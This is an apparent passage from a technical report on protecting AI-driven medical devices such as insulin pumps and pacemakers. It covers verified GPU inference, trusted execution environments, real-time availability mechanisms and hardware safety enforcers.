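*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) is a system built around this test. The GPU computes the network's linear layers, which consist of matrix products and similar operations. An SGX enclave checks each answer and computes the steps between these layers. In VGG16, a well-known image classifier, those steps account for only about 1.5% of the computation.

The ordinary test saves no computation on a fully connected layer when there is only one input. The layer multiplies the input *x*, a single row of numbers, by a weight matrix *W* to give *y* = *xW*. The test would compute *Ws*, which takes as many multiplications as *xW*. A batch of scans could share one computation of *Ws*, but waiting to collect the batch would delay an urgent scan.

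Tramèr and Boneh use the fact that the weights stay the same from one input to the next. The enclave chooses *s* and computes *z* = *Ws* once, in advance. For each input, it then only has to check that:

*y* · *s* = *x* · *z*

With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the check takes 8,192 multiplications, compared with nearly 17 million for the layer itself. Suppose *W* is the matrix *B* from the example above and *x* = (1, 2). The enclave has stored *z* = (10, 11), so *x* · *z* = 32. The correct answer, *y* = (4, 6), gives 20 + 12 = 32 and passes, while an altered answer of (4, 7) gives 34 and fails.

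The enclave can reuse *s* as long as it stays secret, because an attacker who knew *s* could construct an error that passes the checks. Slalom runs two checks per layer, with about a million possible values for each entry of *s*. For a network with 50 layers, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is then less than 1 in 22 billion. With reuse, this bound grows in proportion to the number of checks, so after a million scans the chance that any wrong answer had passed would still be below about 1 in 22,000. The hospital could also choose a new *s* every night.

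In most tests, Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second as running the whole network in the enclave. A network designed to need little computation gained less, with its standard form running 3.6 times as fast. Slalom's check of the GPU's results needs exact arithmetic, so Slalom rounds the weights and inputs to whole-number multiples of a small step. This lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on everyday photographs, but the developer of a model that reads medical scans would have to validate the rounded version on scans.

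A failed check shows that the answer is wrong but doesn't provide the right one. The enclave could compute the layer itself, which is slow but may be acceptable for a single scan.

The test also leaves the scan readable on the GPU. To hide it, Slalom adds random noise *r* to the input *x* before sending it to the GPU. The GPU returns (*x* + *r*)*W* = *xW* + *rW*, and the enclave subtracts *rW*, which it has computed in advance. Slalom uses each *r* only once. With the noise added, Slalom was still 4 to 11 times as fast as the enclave alone.

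### Why precomputed noise failed

Computing *rW* takes as much work as computing the layer itself, and Slalom needs a new *r* for every input. Some later systems avoid this work by preparing a small fixed set of secret vectors, often 10, and mixing them in random proportions for each input. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows that these mixtures are not random enough.

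The integrity attack matters most for a scan reader. In Soter and TSQP, the TEE hides challenges with known answers among the real inputs instead of using Freivalds' test. If the GPU returns a wrong result for a challenge, the TEE stops trusting it. This works only if the GPU cannot distinguish challenges from real inputs, but each challenge is a mixture of the same stored vectors.

Suppose a system stores only two vectors, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In every mixture of them, the third number is the sum of the first two. An attacker who notices this can recognize (3, 4, 7) as a challenge and (3, 4, 5) as a real input, then answer challenges correctly and falsify the results for real inputs. In practice, the vectors have thousands of entries, so real inputs almost never fit the pattern by chance. The attacker finds the pattern by collecting two separate sets of inputs and calculating what they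 have in common.

In simulations, once Saini and colleagues had collected enough inputs, they recognized the challenges every time. Using more stored vectors, or a random selection of them each time, only meant the attacker had to collect more data. A related attack on a system that hides a model's weights recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter language model in about six minutes. Neither attack requires a flaw in the TEE itself.

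Generating fresh noise for every use fixes the weakness, but it requires the TEE to do the full multiplication. In the weight-hiding system, this made processing 37 to 55 times slower and increased the wait for the first word from 3.61 to 187 seconds. Saini and colleagues did not measure how much repairing the integrity check would slow processing. Freivalds' test looks like a better replacement for that check, because the TEE keeps *s* secret and sends the GPU no challenges to recognize. Slalom also avoids the weakness as long as its enclave never reuses noise.

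### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need for a TEE. The cloud company first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds the company to one model without revealing it. For each scan, it returns the result with a proof that the committed model produced that result from that scan. The hospital checks the proof with ordinary software. A stolen attestation key or a flaw in the cloud company's processor would not help an attacker forge a proof.

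The drawback is the work needed to produce the proof. Tramèr and Boneh compared Slalom with SafetyNets, a proof system from 2017:

| Method | Trusted hardware | Protects integrity | Speed relative to running everything in an SGX enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNets proof | None | Yes | At most 1/200 |
| Whole network in the enclave | Processor | Yes | 1 |
| Slalom | Processor | Yes | 4 to 20 |
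| Unprotected GPU | None | No | At least 50 |

By these figures, the proof was at least 10,000 times slower than the unprotected GPU. The comparison dates from 2018 and is a poor guide to how slow proofs are now. A hospital would need timings from a current system on a model as large as its own.

SafetyNets also did not hide the input, so the cloud company could read the scan. A hospital that wants secrecy would still need a TEE or some form of encryption.

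Slow proofs could still be useful for audits, where the proof can arrive after the report. The hospital could keep every signed result and later demand proofs for a random 10% of them. If an attacker had altered 20 reports, the audit would catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. But by then, clinicians might already have acted on the false reports.

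## Keeping safety code running on time in small devices

An insulin pump has to deliver each dose on schedule, under the control of a small battery-powered microcontroller. This chip combines a processor, some memory and peripherals such as timers, a radio and the circuit that drives the motor. The microcontroller usually runs a real-time operating system (RTOS), which switches between tasks so that each finishes before its deadline.

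These operating systems often do little to keep tasks apart. *SMARM+* (2026) notes that FreeRTOS, the most common one in commercial real-time devices, gives every task access to all of the chip's resources by default. It also cites a FreeRTOS flaw that let attackers run code remotely. In a pump built this way, one bug in the radio task could overwrite the dose limit.

### Two worlds on one chip

Arm's TrustZone, which the pain-scoring phone also uses, keeps a small amount of trusted code in a secure world, separate from the normal world that contains the operating system and everything else. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) explains how the microcontroller version assigns memory, peripherals and interrupts to each world.

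The chip maker permanently sets some memory address ranges as secure or normal, and secure software can set others while the device runs. Secure software can also reserve many peripherals for one world, but some chips have peripherals that stay open to both. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor leave its current task and run a handler. Secure software assigns each interrupt to a world through a register that only the secure world can write, and secure interrupts can take priority over normal ones.

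However, both worlds take turns on the same processor core, so TrustZone separates what they can access but does not by itself guarantee processor time to either.

### Who owns the pump motor

Suppose the AI model runs in the normal world and proposes 10 units per hour, and the GlucOS clamp runs in the secure world and reduces this to 7.

If the motor belongs to the normal world, the clamp returns 7 to the pump driver, which writes the command to the motor's control register. Malware that controls the RTOS can cause an overdose without altering the clamp's code, either by writing a different command to the register or by starting the motor without calling the clamp.

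If the motor belongs to the secure world, any normal-world write to its register causes a fault. The clamp computes 7, a secure driver starts the motor, and a secure timer stops it. If the timer were in the normal world, malware could keep the motor running after a correct start. This arrangement adds the motor driver to the trusted computing base and works only if the chip lets the secure world reserve the motor peripheral.

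The glucose sensor is outside the chip, and its readings usually arrive by radio through the normal world. *Trusted Operations on Sensor Data* (Janjua, Joosen and colleagues, 2018) describes a protocol for this situation on phones with TrustZone. An external sensor proves its identity to the secure world and shows that its reading is fresh, without needing a clock. Malware can then block a reading but can't forge or replay one, provided the sensor protects its key.

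Every check also requires the processor to switch between TrustZone's normal and secure worlds. *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (2019) proposes checking actuator commands inside TrustZone. To limit the overhead of switching, *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023) proposes checking only some commands, selected using game theory. That may be a reasonable compromise for a device that issues commands rapidly, but a pump that makes a decision every five minutes can check every command.

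### A check that never runs

Even when the secure world controls the motor, malware can interfere with treatment. Secure code often runs only when the normal world calls it, so the malware can prevent it from running by never making the call. It can also withhold glucose readings, or slow the processor's clock until the check finishes too late. *GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) calls such designs passive, because they can prove that an action took place but can't make it happen.

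Researchers have proposed many ways to guarantee availability with TrustZone, but Habeeb and Chen (2026) report in *Ringmaster* that they had difficulty finding real products that use them, and that deployed devices appear to use TrustZone mostly for secure boot and cryptography. The evidence for the designs below comes from prototypes and simulations, not from medical devices in use.

### Reserving processor time

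RT-TEE (2022) lets the secure world control the processor's schedule. *Demo* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists three things RT-TEE needs from the hardware: a way to control all access to devices, a secure timer that can take the processor back from untrusted software, and a clock that software can't change.

Its scheduler has two layers. The top layer divides processor time between the worlds, and a separate scheduler in each world chooses which task to run. Only the top layer and the secure world's scheduler have to be trusted, so the normal world can keep its complicated scheduler.

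Suppose the top layer gives the secure world 2 milliseconds in every 10. The secure world might run for the first 2 milliseconds of one period and the last 2 of the next, leaving a gap of 16 milliseconds. Giving it 1 millisecond in every 5 keeps its share of processor time the same and cuts the longest gap to 8 milliseconds, but requires more switching.

RT-TEE also controls access to devices. One monitor checks which device a task is addressing and the parameters it uses, and another prevents untrusted tasks from occupying a device for too long. To keep large drivers out of the trusted code, RT-TEE records in advance the messages that a driver sends to a device and replays them when needed.

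In a drone simulation, an attacker who controlled the normal world halved the processor's speed. With an ordinary TEE, the drone strayed more than 3 meters from its path and crashed into machinery. RT-TEE blocked the speed change while critical tasks were running, and the drone stayed close to its path. This is useful evidence that RT-TEE can resist one attack, but the demonstration measured position error rather than how late each task finished.

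Protected tasks in such designs usually have no network connection or file system. Ringmaster addresses this by letting a protected task place requests to Linux in a shared queue and continue without waiting for the answer. If Linux does not carry out the requests, the task keeps running on a small trusted operating system with its own device drivers. In tests on a Raspberry Pi 4, Ringmaster reduced throughput by 0% to 3%.

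Habeeb and Chen mention AI-enhanced medical devices as a possible use. Ringmaster needs a larger processor than a typical pump has, so it would suit a phone or bedside controller better. It also needs a timer interrupt that Linux can't block and independent control of power and clock speed. It leaves physical attacks, side channels and competition for shared hardware such as caches to other defenses.

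### Guaranteeing that an event triggers the code

GAROTA is for much smaller chips that don't have TrustZone. It adds a circuit beside the processor that watches which instruction is running, which memory addresses software is writing to, and whether interrupts are enabled. The manufacturer chooses a trigger, such as a timer, a sensor signal or an incoming network message, and the trusted code to run in response.

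The circuit resets the chip if untrusted software tries to change the trigger, alter the program memory or turn off interrupts. It also resets the chip if anything interrupts the trusted code or writes to data memory while that code is running. After every reset, the trusted code runs before any other application, so an attempt to stop it makes it start again.

Aliaj and colleagues added GAROTA to an open-source version of the MSP430, a common low-power microcontroller. It added 42 logic elements (2.3%) and 33 registers (4.8%), and by default it reserves 2 kilobytes of program memory. They measured no discernible slowdown and used formal methods to verify the circuit. They assume that the trusted code is correct, that the initial configuration is secure and that the attacker has no physical access. For network triggers, they also assume that nobody blocks the messages.

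The formal guarantee is that the trusted code will run eventually, with no stated deadline, which is a limitation for a medical device. The trusted code can also delay other work while it runs. In one example, it sounds a temperature alarm by counting to 100 million with interrupts turned off. This takes more than six seconds even at 16 megahertz, the fastest speed typical of these chips, and one count per clock cycle. That is acceptable for an alarm but not for a device with other urgent work.

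GAROTA's rules also do not reserve output ports for the trusted code. In a pump, the dose check would still run every five minutes, but malware could drive the motor directly between checks. The pump would need another rule that only trusted code can operate the motor.

### Proving that the code ran

A proof of execution extends attestation to show that a particular piece of code ran and produced a particular output. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) introduced APEX, then called VAPE, in which a hardware circuit controls a one-bit flag that no software can write. The circuit clears the flag if anything interrupts the code, changes its data while it runs, or alters the code or its output before the device signs the proof. The signed proof covers the flag, the code and the output.

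A pump could use APEX to prove to a phone that it had run the dose check, and the phone could sound an alarm if no proof arrived. But APEX can't make the check run. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) notes that, by default, APEX also doesn't protect against attacks that change the order in which the code's instructions run. According to Aliaj and colleagues, APEX needs somewhat more hardware than GAROTA.

APEX also requires the code to run without interruption, but an RTOS has to switch between tasks. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes designed a successor, PEARTS, that allows interruptions. While other tasks run, TrustZone closes off the protected task's memory and peripherals. If another task tries to use them, PEARTS records the attempt and then allows it, in case the other task is urgent. The signed report includes these attempts and the time of every switch, so the recipient can judge whether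 to trust the output.

With PEARTS, handling an interrupt took at most 119 clock cycles, or about 1.1 microseconds, on a 110-megahertz microcontroller running FreeRTOS. The protected task ran 10.6% to 19.8% slower when it was the only task. The trusted part of PEARTS has 569 lines of code. PEARTS does not guarantee that a compromised RTOS will schedule the task, so for a pump it detects missing or delayed treatment but does not prevent it.

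### When security work causes the delay

Secure code often turns off normal-world interrupts while it runs, so that malware can't interfere halfway through. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing*, show that this can make the RTOS lose track of time. An RTOS counts regular timer interrupts, called ticks, but the hardware remembers only one missed tick. The number lost is:

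lost ticks = max(0, ⌊(φ + *A*) / *T*⌋ − 1)

- *T* is the time between ticks.
- *A* is how long the secure code runs.
- φ is the time since the last tick when the secure code starts.
- ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number.

If the RTOS has a tick every millisecond, and secure code starts 0.4 milliseconds after a tick and runs for 5.8 milliseconds, six ticks occur while the code runs and the RTOS loses five of them. In tests, measuring 256 kilobytes of program memory for attestation made the RTOS lose about 0.2 seconds, and installing a 128-kilobyte update made it lose 2.9 seconds.

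Suppose a pump should run its motor for 2 seconds, timed by the RTOS, and a 2.9-second update starts just after the motor does. The RTOS misses its ticks during the update, so the motor runs for 4.9 seconds in total. The proposed repair, which takes 118 lines of code on FreeRTOS, lets the secure world count the missed ticks and correct the RTOS afterward. The motor would then stop as soon as the update ended, after 2.9 seconds, which is still too long. To stop the motor on time, the pump needs a separate hardware timer or a rule against updating while the motor is running.

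Defenses that shut down a compromised device cause a different kind of delay. *Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Caulfield, Kamran and Asokan, 2025) gives the example of a syringe pump with a flaw in its Wi-Fi task. Many defenses would reset the whole pump after detecting an attack, which also stops motor control and patient monitoring.

The PAIR design stops only the compromised task. When a hardware monitor detects that an attacker has hijacked a task's program flow, PAIR sends an interrupt that software can't block, ends the task and bars it from running again until a trusted update. Switching to another task takes about 136 microseconds, and PAIR increases hardware and memory use by up to about 2.3%. In a simulated syringe pump, the other tasks kept working. PAIR depends on the monitor to detect an attack, though, and an attacker might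 write a false dose into shared memory without hijacking any program flow. If the compromised task controls the pump's motor, ending it also stops the treatment.

### Five minutes and ten milliseconds

Whether these delays matter depends on the deadline. A pump that decides every five minutes has 300 seconds before its next decision. A pacemaker must stimulate the heart promptly if no natural beat arrives, so suppose it has 10 milliseconds to deliver the pulse. The table compares the delays with both deadlines. The figures come from different chips, so they show only the rough scale.

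| Source of delay | Length | Share of the five-minute cycle | Fits within 10 milliseconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt handling in PEARTS | 0.0011 ms | Under 0.001% | Yes |
| Switching tasks in PAIR | 0.14 ms | Under 0.001% | Yes |
| Longest gap with 2 ms reserved in every 10 | 16 ms | 0.005% | No |
| Attestation of 256 kilobytes | 238 ms | 0.08% | No |
| Update of 128 kilobytes | 2,900 ms | 1% | No |

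Delays also add up when several tasks share a processor. Caulfield and colleagues use a standard formula for a task's longest response time, *R*:

*R* = *C* + *B* + Σ ⌈*R* / *T*ⱼ⌉ *C*ⱼ

- *C* is the longest time the task itself needs.
- *B* is the time it may have to wait for work that it can't interrupt.
- *C*ⱼ is the time needed by each higher-priority task *j*, which runs once every *T*ⱼ.
- ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.

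Because *R* appears on both sides, engineers start with *C* + *B* and repeat the calculation until the answer stops changing.

Suppose the pacing task needs 1 millisecond, and a higher-priority task that reads the heart signal needs 0.5 milliseconds in every 2. Without blocking, *R* is 1.5 milliseconds, well within the deadline. If attestation blocks both tasks for 238 milliseconds, *R* rises to 319 milliseconds, because the signal task also has to catch up. A dose check that needs 20 milliseconds on the same chip would take about 3.9 seconds to finish, including the wait for a 2.9-second update, but that is only 1.3% of its cycle.

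The pump can therefore use almost any of these mechanisms if its motor has a separate timer. A pacemaker would have to split its attestation into very short pieces or run its pacing on separate hardware.

### Watchdogs and the safe state

A watchdog is a hardware timer that resets the device unless software restarts the timer before it runs out. An ordinary watchdog catches crashes well, but malware that has disabled the dose check can keep restarting the timer. Aliaj and colleagues describe earlier designs, one using a separate processor and another using TrustZone, with an authenticated watchdog that forces a reset unless a trusted controller authorizes the device to continue. A pump could do something similar locally by letting only a completed dose check restart the timer.

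A reset can also undo the clamp if the running total of extra insulin, *H*, is in ordinary memory. Each reset erases *H*, which has the same effect as restoring an old dosing record, so the protected storage for *H* must also survive resets.

Designers also have to decide what the device does while the check isn't running. For a pump that delivers an opioid painkiller, stopping and sounding an alarm is usually safer, because an overdose can stop the patient's breathing. But stopping a ventilator, or an infusion that maintains blood pressure, can kill the patient within minutes.

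Insulin falls between these cases. A pump can stop for a short time without much danger, but not for days, so King's design falls back to the background rate. An attacker can exploit this fallback. In the earlier example, the reactive model would normally cut delivery after the malicious model delivered 3 extra units. If malware then blocks the sensor readings, the pump returns to 1 unit per hour and does not correct for the extra insulin. A protected check that stores *H* could instead withhold background insulin for up to three hours. This might leave glucose too high if the patient really had eaten, but that is less urgent than a severe low.

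A pacemaker's fallback has to keep pacing the heart at a fixed rate, because some patients' hearts do not beat fast enough on their own. Pacing also has to continue while the processor restarts, which is a good reason to build the timing rules for pacing into a circuit.

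## Safety rules built into FPGAs and ASICs

Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and at least three of them died. Earlier models had hardware interlocks, which are circuits that keep the beam off when the settings are unsafe. The manufacturer left most of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The older Therac-20 had some of the same software errors, but its interlocks prevented overdoses.

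A hardware enforcer extends this protection to cases where an attacker has taken over the software. It is a circuit between the software and an actuator, such as a pump motor or the wire that paces a heart, and it blocks or corrects commands that break a fixed rule. Every command to the actuator must pass through the circuit, and the main processor must not be able to rewrite the rule.

For an insulin pump, the rule could be as simple as a minimum time between motor steps, which needs only a timer. If each step delivers 0.05 units and the limit is 4 units per hour, or 80 steps, the minimum is 45 seconds. A counter that resets every hour would be less safe, because malware could run 80 steps just before the reset and 80 just after. A pump that also gives one-off doses at meals would need a second rule for those.

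### A safe controller in separate hardware

Early versions of the Simplex pattern ran the complex controller, the safe controller and the decision module as programs on one computer. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) point out that errors in the operating system or the microprocessor can then defeat the safety protection, even if the programs are proven correct. Their System-Level Simplex Architecture moves the safe controller and the decision module into separate hardware, such as an FPGA. The FPGA can still read the sensors and drive the actuator if the main computer crashes or an attacker takes it over, so the operating system is no longer part of the trusted computing base.

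Bak and colleagues applied the design to a pacemaker and to an inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart must keep upright. They injected faults into the pendulum's control software and operating system, and the design withstood them. For the pacemaker, they compared the design's safety guarantees with those of an earlier generation of pacemaker. The experimental evidence therefore comes mainly from the pendulum.

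Bak (2009), in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture*, used a model checker, which examines every state a design can reach, to help develop and verify the decision module. The hardware code was then generated automatically from the checked model. Generating the code this way avoids a weakness of the GlucOS proof, which depends on people copying the app's code correctly by hand.

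### An FPGA that watches the software's timing

A decision module that monitors only the physical system can't detect an attack until that system starts to behave abnormally. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) added a check on how long the control software takes to run. Real-time control software usually does the same work in every cycle, so extra code shows up as a delay.

They tested this on an inverted pendulum whose controller ran 50 times a second on a Linux computer. The computer sent the FPGA a short message whenever the control task started or finished, and more messages while idle. Without the idle messages, an attacker could have let the control task run normally and used the spare time for something else.

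The control task took between 4.8 and 5.4 microseconds. The FPGA accepted 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds to allow for small variations in the connection. If a message came too early or too late, the FPGA raised an alarm and switched to its own safe controller.

To imitate malicious code, Mohan and colleagues added a loop of arithmetic to the control task. Even the shortest loop pushed the timing out of range, and the FPGA could detect such a change within 5.7 microseconds. When they instead commanded full motor voltage and monitored only the pendulum's movement, detection took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds.

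These results depend on very regular software. Mohan and colleagues turned off interrupts during the control task and reserved a processor core for it. Timing would also be a poor defense against altered AI models, because a neural network usually performs the same operations whatever its weights are. Replacing the weights would leave the timing almost unchanged, so the decision module would have to catch the resulting commands.

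The decision module, like every enforcer, protects only against dangers its designers anticipated. Mohan and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, malware that damaged industrial motors by running them alternately too fast and too slow. A decision module that did not monitor motor speed would have let the malware's commands through.

### Five timing rules for a pacemaker

Pacemakers are well suited to an enforcer because their most important rules are few and mostly concern timing. A dual-chamber pacemaker has one wire in an upper chamber of the heart (an atrium) and one in a lower chamber (a ventricle). It senses natural beats through these wires and sends an electrical pulse when a beat doesn't arrive on time.

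Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2017), in *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems*, placed an enforcer between the heart and the pacemaker's controller. It can enforce five rules:

1. The pacemaker never paces both chambers at the same moment.
2. After an atrial beat, natural or paced, a ventricular beat follows within a set time.
3. After a ventricular beat, an atrial beat follows within a set time.
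4. After a ventricular beat, the next one does not come before a shortest interval has passed.
5. After a ventricular beat, the next one comes before a longest interval has passed.

The enforcer divides time into one-millisecond ticks. In each tick, it reads the signals from the heart, corrects them if they break a rule, and passes them to the controller. It then reads the controller's commands. If a command is compatible with the rules, the enforcer passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes a compatible one. Finally, it updates its timers.

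Pinisetty and colleagues define three requirements for the enforcer mathematically. Its output must always leave a way to satisfy the rules, it must leave acceptable commands unchanged, and it must respond within the same tick. The second requirement means that a properly working pacemaker behaves exactly as the cardiologist programmed it. The third rules out security methods that hold suspicious commands for later inspection, because pacing can't be delayed.

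An enforcer can exist only if every situation it might reach offers at least one permitted next step. Rules that are reasonable separately can conflict when combined. Suppose rule 2 requires a ventricular beat within 150 milliseconds of an atrial beat, and rule 4 requires at least 500 milliseconds between ventricular beats. If a natural atrial beat comes 300 milliseconds after a ventricular beat, rule 2 requires another ventricular beat by 450 milliseconds, but rule 4 forbids one until 500. An ordinary pacemaker resolves this by delaying the pulse until 500. Pinisetty and colleagues leave general priorities between rules to future work, so engineers have to settle such conflicts before they build the circuit.

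Counting in ticks introduces a timing error of less than one millisecond, well within the 5 milliseconds that the pacemaker specification tolerates.

The 2017 tests ran the enforcer as software on an 800-megahertz ARM processor with a simulated heart. Each rule added 0.67% to 1.42% to the running time with a detailed heart model, and 6.59% to 10.14% with a simple one. These percentages are a poor guide to the overhead on a real device, because the running time includes simulating the heart. The added time was similar with both models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7 microseconds per tick.

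### Pacing too fast, or not at all

Suppose a patient has no natural ventricular beats, the shortest interval is 500 milliseconds and the longest is 1,000. These limits correspond to 120 and 60 beats per minute. Malware takes over the controller just after a normal pulse and starts pacing every 300 milliseconds, or 200 times a minute. Rule 4 then works as follows:

| Time of the command (ms) | Time since the last pulse that reached the heart (ms) | What the enforcer does |
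|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | Blocks the pulse |
| 600 | 600 | Lets it through |
| 900 | 300 | Blocks the pulse |
| 1,200 | 600 | Lets it through |

The heart receives a pulse every 600 milliseconds, or 100 beats per minute. The enforcer has to handle each command in the tick it arrives, so it can't save the blocked pulse and release it at 500 milliseconds. Malware that sent a command every millisecond would get one through every 500 milliseconds, or 120 beats per minute, which is the fastest rate the rule allows.

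If the malware stops pacing altogether, rule 5 applies. When the timer reaches 1,000 milliseconds, the enforcer generates a pulse itself, and again every second after that. The patient gets 60 beats per minute, which may be too slow for climbing stairs but should keep them alive at rest.

A natural beat restarts both timers. If one occurs at 700 milliseconds, the next pulse cannot come before 1,200 and must come by 1,700. The enforcer cannot prevent a natural beat that comes too early, so a later version of rule 4 restricts only paced beats.

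This dependence on sensed beats is a weakness, because electrical interference that looks like a natural beat every 800 milliseconds keeps restarting the timers, and neither the controller nor the enforcer sends a pulse. An attacker can also stay within the rules and pace at 120 beats per minute all night. That wastes the battery and could strain the heart, although it is far less dangerous than 200 beats per minute or no beats at all.

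For comparison, *Security of Pacemakers using Runtime Verification* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues) proposes a wearable monitor that checks similar rules from outside the body. It responds to an FDA recall of about 465,000 pacemakers that were vulnerable to hacking. The monitor reads the heart's electrical activity through the skin and sounds an alarm if the timing breaks a rule. It works with pacemakers that patients already have, and a mistake in it causes only a false or missing alarm. But it can't block a pulse or supply a missing one, and a patient whose heart has stopped may not be able to respond to an alarm.

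### From rules to a circuit

An enforcer that runs as software on the pacemaker's own processor is exposed to the same malware as the controller. *Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware* (2019) therefore proposes building the rules into custom hardware for each patient and verifying that hardware with a model checker. This is meant to guarantee a safe minimum of treatment at all times.

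Roop (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, gives figures for circuits of this kind on a CPLD, a smaller chip related to the FPGA. The basic building block of a CPLD is the logic element.

| Rules in the circuit | Logic elements | Minimum added delay | Estimated power at 100 kHz | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 8 | 8.2 ns | 0.03 mW | Under 0.01 s |
| Rule 4 | 158 | 90 ns | 0.05 mW | Under 0.01 s |
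| All five, in compact form | 343 | 206 ns | 0.07 mW | 0.08 s |
| All five, as separate rules joined by "and" | 761 | Not given | Not given | 12.6 s |

The delay and power figures assume different clock speeds. The circuit adds 206 nanoseconds of delay at its maximum speed and 20 microseconds at 100 kilohertz, the speed used for the power estimate. Both delays are negligible for a pacemaker.

*Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware* describes the overhead as minimal, but the power use is a concern because an implant has very little energy to spare. If a pacemaker's battery stores 2.8 watt-hours, a circuit that uses 0.07 milliwatts would drain it in 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years, even if the pacemaker itself used no power. The power estimate covers only dynamic power, which is used when signals switch. An ASIC with the same rules should use much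 less power, and an insulin pump with a replaceable battery could use the CPLD.

To verify the circuit, the model checker shows that from any permitted state, every combination of inputs leads to another permitted state. Since the circuit starts in a permitted state, it can never leave the permitted set. The proof covers all possible commands, including attacks nobody has thought of. It applies only to the circuit's description, so the manufacturer still has to trust the tools that turn it into a chip, and to ensure that nobody alters the chip or its configuration file.

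Roop argues that the whole system's failure rate becomes that of the enforcer alone, because the enforcer takes over if the pacemaker fails. This is reasonable for controller failures, but the enforcer can't compensate for a broken wire or an empty battery. The enforcer also creates a new way to fail, since a faulty one could block correct pulses from a healthy pacemaker. Roop acknowledges this danger, calling runtime enforcers "omnipotent."

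### FPGA, ASIC or analogue interlock

Engineers can build the same rule in several ways. The simplest is an analogue interlock, which uses parts such as resistors, capacitors and relays and has no stored program. For example, a capacitor that charges through a resistor can block a new pulse until its voltage reaches half the supply voltage. This takes:

*t* = *RC* ln 2 ≈ 0.69 *RC*

- *R* is the resistance in ohms.
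- *C* is the capacitance in farads.

With a 1-megohm resistor and a 0.72-microfarad capacitor, *t* is about 500 milliseconds. But if each part can be 5% above or below its stated value, the interval can range from about 450 to 550 milliseconds. That is too imprecise for a pacemaker with a tolerance of 5 milliseconds, though it could be enough for a crude limit on how long a pump motor runs.

| | FPGA | ASIC | Analogue interlock |
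|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the rule | Load a new configuration file | Make and install a new chip | Adjust or replace parts |
| Verification | Model checker, plus a check that the right file is loaded | Model checker, plus tests of the finished chip | Calculation and measurement, practical only for simple rules |
| Cost | Low to develop, higher per chip | High to develop, low per chip in large numbers | Low for one simple rule |
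| Random bit errors | Can change the rule itself | Can disturb a timer but not fixed wiring | No stored bits, but parts drift with age and temperature |

An FPGA protects a safety rule only if the main processor cannot load a new configuration. Mohan and colleagues recommend against any reconfiguration while the system is running, and suggest using an ASIC as one way to prevent it.

The choice also depends on how many devices the manufacturer expects to sell. Suppose an ASIC costs $2 million to develop and $1 per chip, while an FPGA costs $10 per chip and almost nothing extra to develop. The ASIC becomes cheaper after about 222,000 devices. At these prices, a separate ASIC for each patient would be too expensive, so patient-specific hardware would have to use a programmable chip or an ASIC with a few adjustable limits.

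Random bit errors occur when a particle, such as a neutron produced by cosmic radiation, flips a stored bit. In an ASIC with fixed limits, such an error can change the timers but not the rule. Suppose the timer has counted 480 milliseconds since the last beat, and the bit worth 512 flips from 0 to 1. The timer now reads 992, so the enforcer sends a pulse 8 milliseconds later, at 488 milliseconds instead of 1,000. The patient gets one early pulse, and the error is cleared when the timer restarts from zero.

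Many FPGAs hold their configuration in memory whose bits can flip in the same way. One flipped bit might disconnect the comparison with the shortest interval, and the rule would stay broken until the chip reloaded its configuration. If a flip occurs once per million hours of operation, a device running continuously would average one every 114 years. But 10,000 such devices would have about 88 flips a year, although most would affect parts of the chip that the enforcer does not use.

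Engineers can build three copies of the circuit and use the majority result, or have the chip repeatedly compare its configuration with a stored copy. They can also choose an FPGA that keeps its configuration in flash memory, which is much less prone to these errors.

### When the rule is wrong or the patient changes

Fixed rules are attractive because nobody can change them remotely, whether through malware or with a stolen password for the hospital's programming device. Like the GlucOS clamp, the circuit also stays small and unchanged when engineers update the software around it.

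But the enforcer applies a wrong rule as strictly as a right one. Suppose someone enters a shortest interval of 700 milliseconds when the patient needs 500. The circuit blocks pacing above about 86 beats per minute, and the patient feels faint climbing stairs. The model checker would not detect this mistake, because the circuit enforces the 700-millisecond rule perfectly. The checker can detect contradictions, such as a shortest interval of 1,100 milliseconds and a longest of 1,000.

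Patients' needs also change. Cardiologists adjust a pacemaker's settings by radio after implanting it, and a child who uses an insulin pump needs more insulin as they grow. If the limits were permanently wired into an implanted chip, changing them would require surgery.

A sensible compromise is to fix the outer limits for all patients and let a clinician adjust a set of inner limits. Adjusting them could require both a password and a physical action, such as holding a magnet against the patient's chest. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance similarly recommends "non-routine signals of intent based on physical actions," such as a momentary switch, for commands that could cause harm if an unauthorized person sent them.

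The outer limits then have to be loose enough for almost every patient, which makes them less protective. For instance, if malware bypassed the inner limit, a fixed minimum interval of 333 milliseconds would still let it pace a resting patient at 180 beats per minute.

### No tests with modern AI controllers

None of these projects tested its enforcer with a modern AI controller or in a patient. The pacemaker tests used a simple implementation of a conventional specification, and S3A used a conventional program to balance its pendulum.

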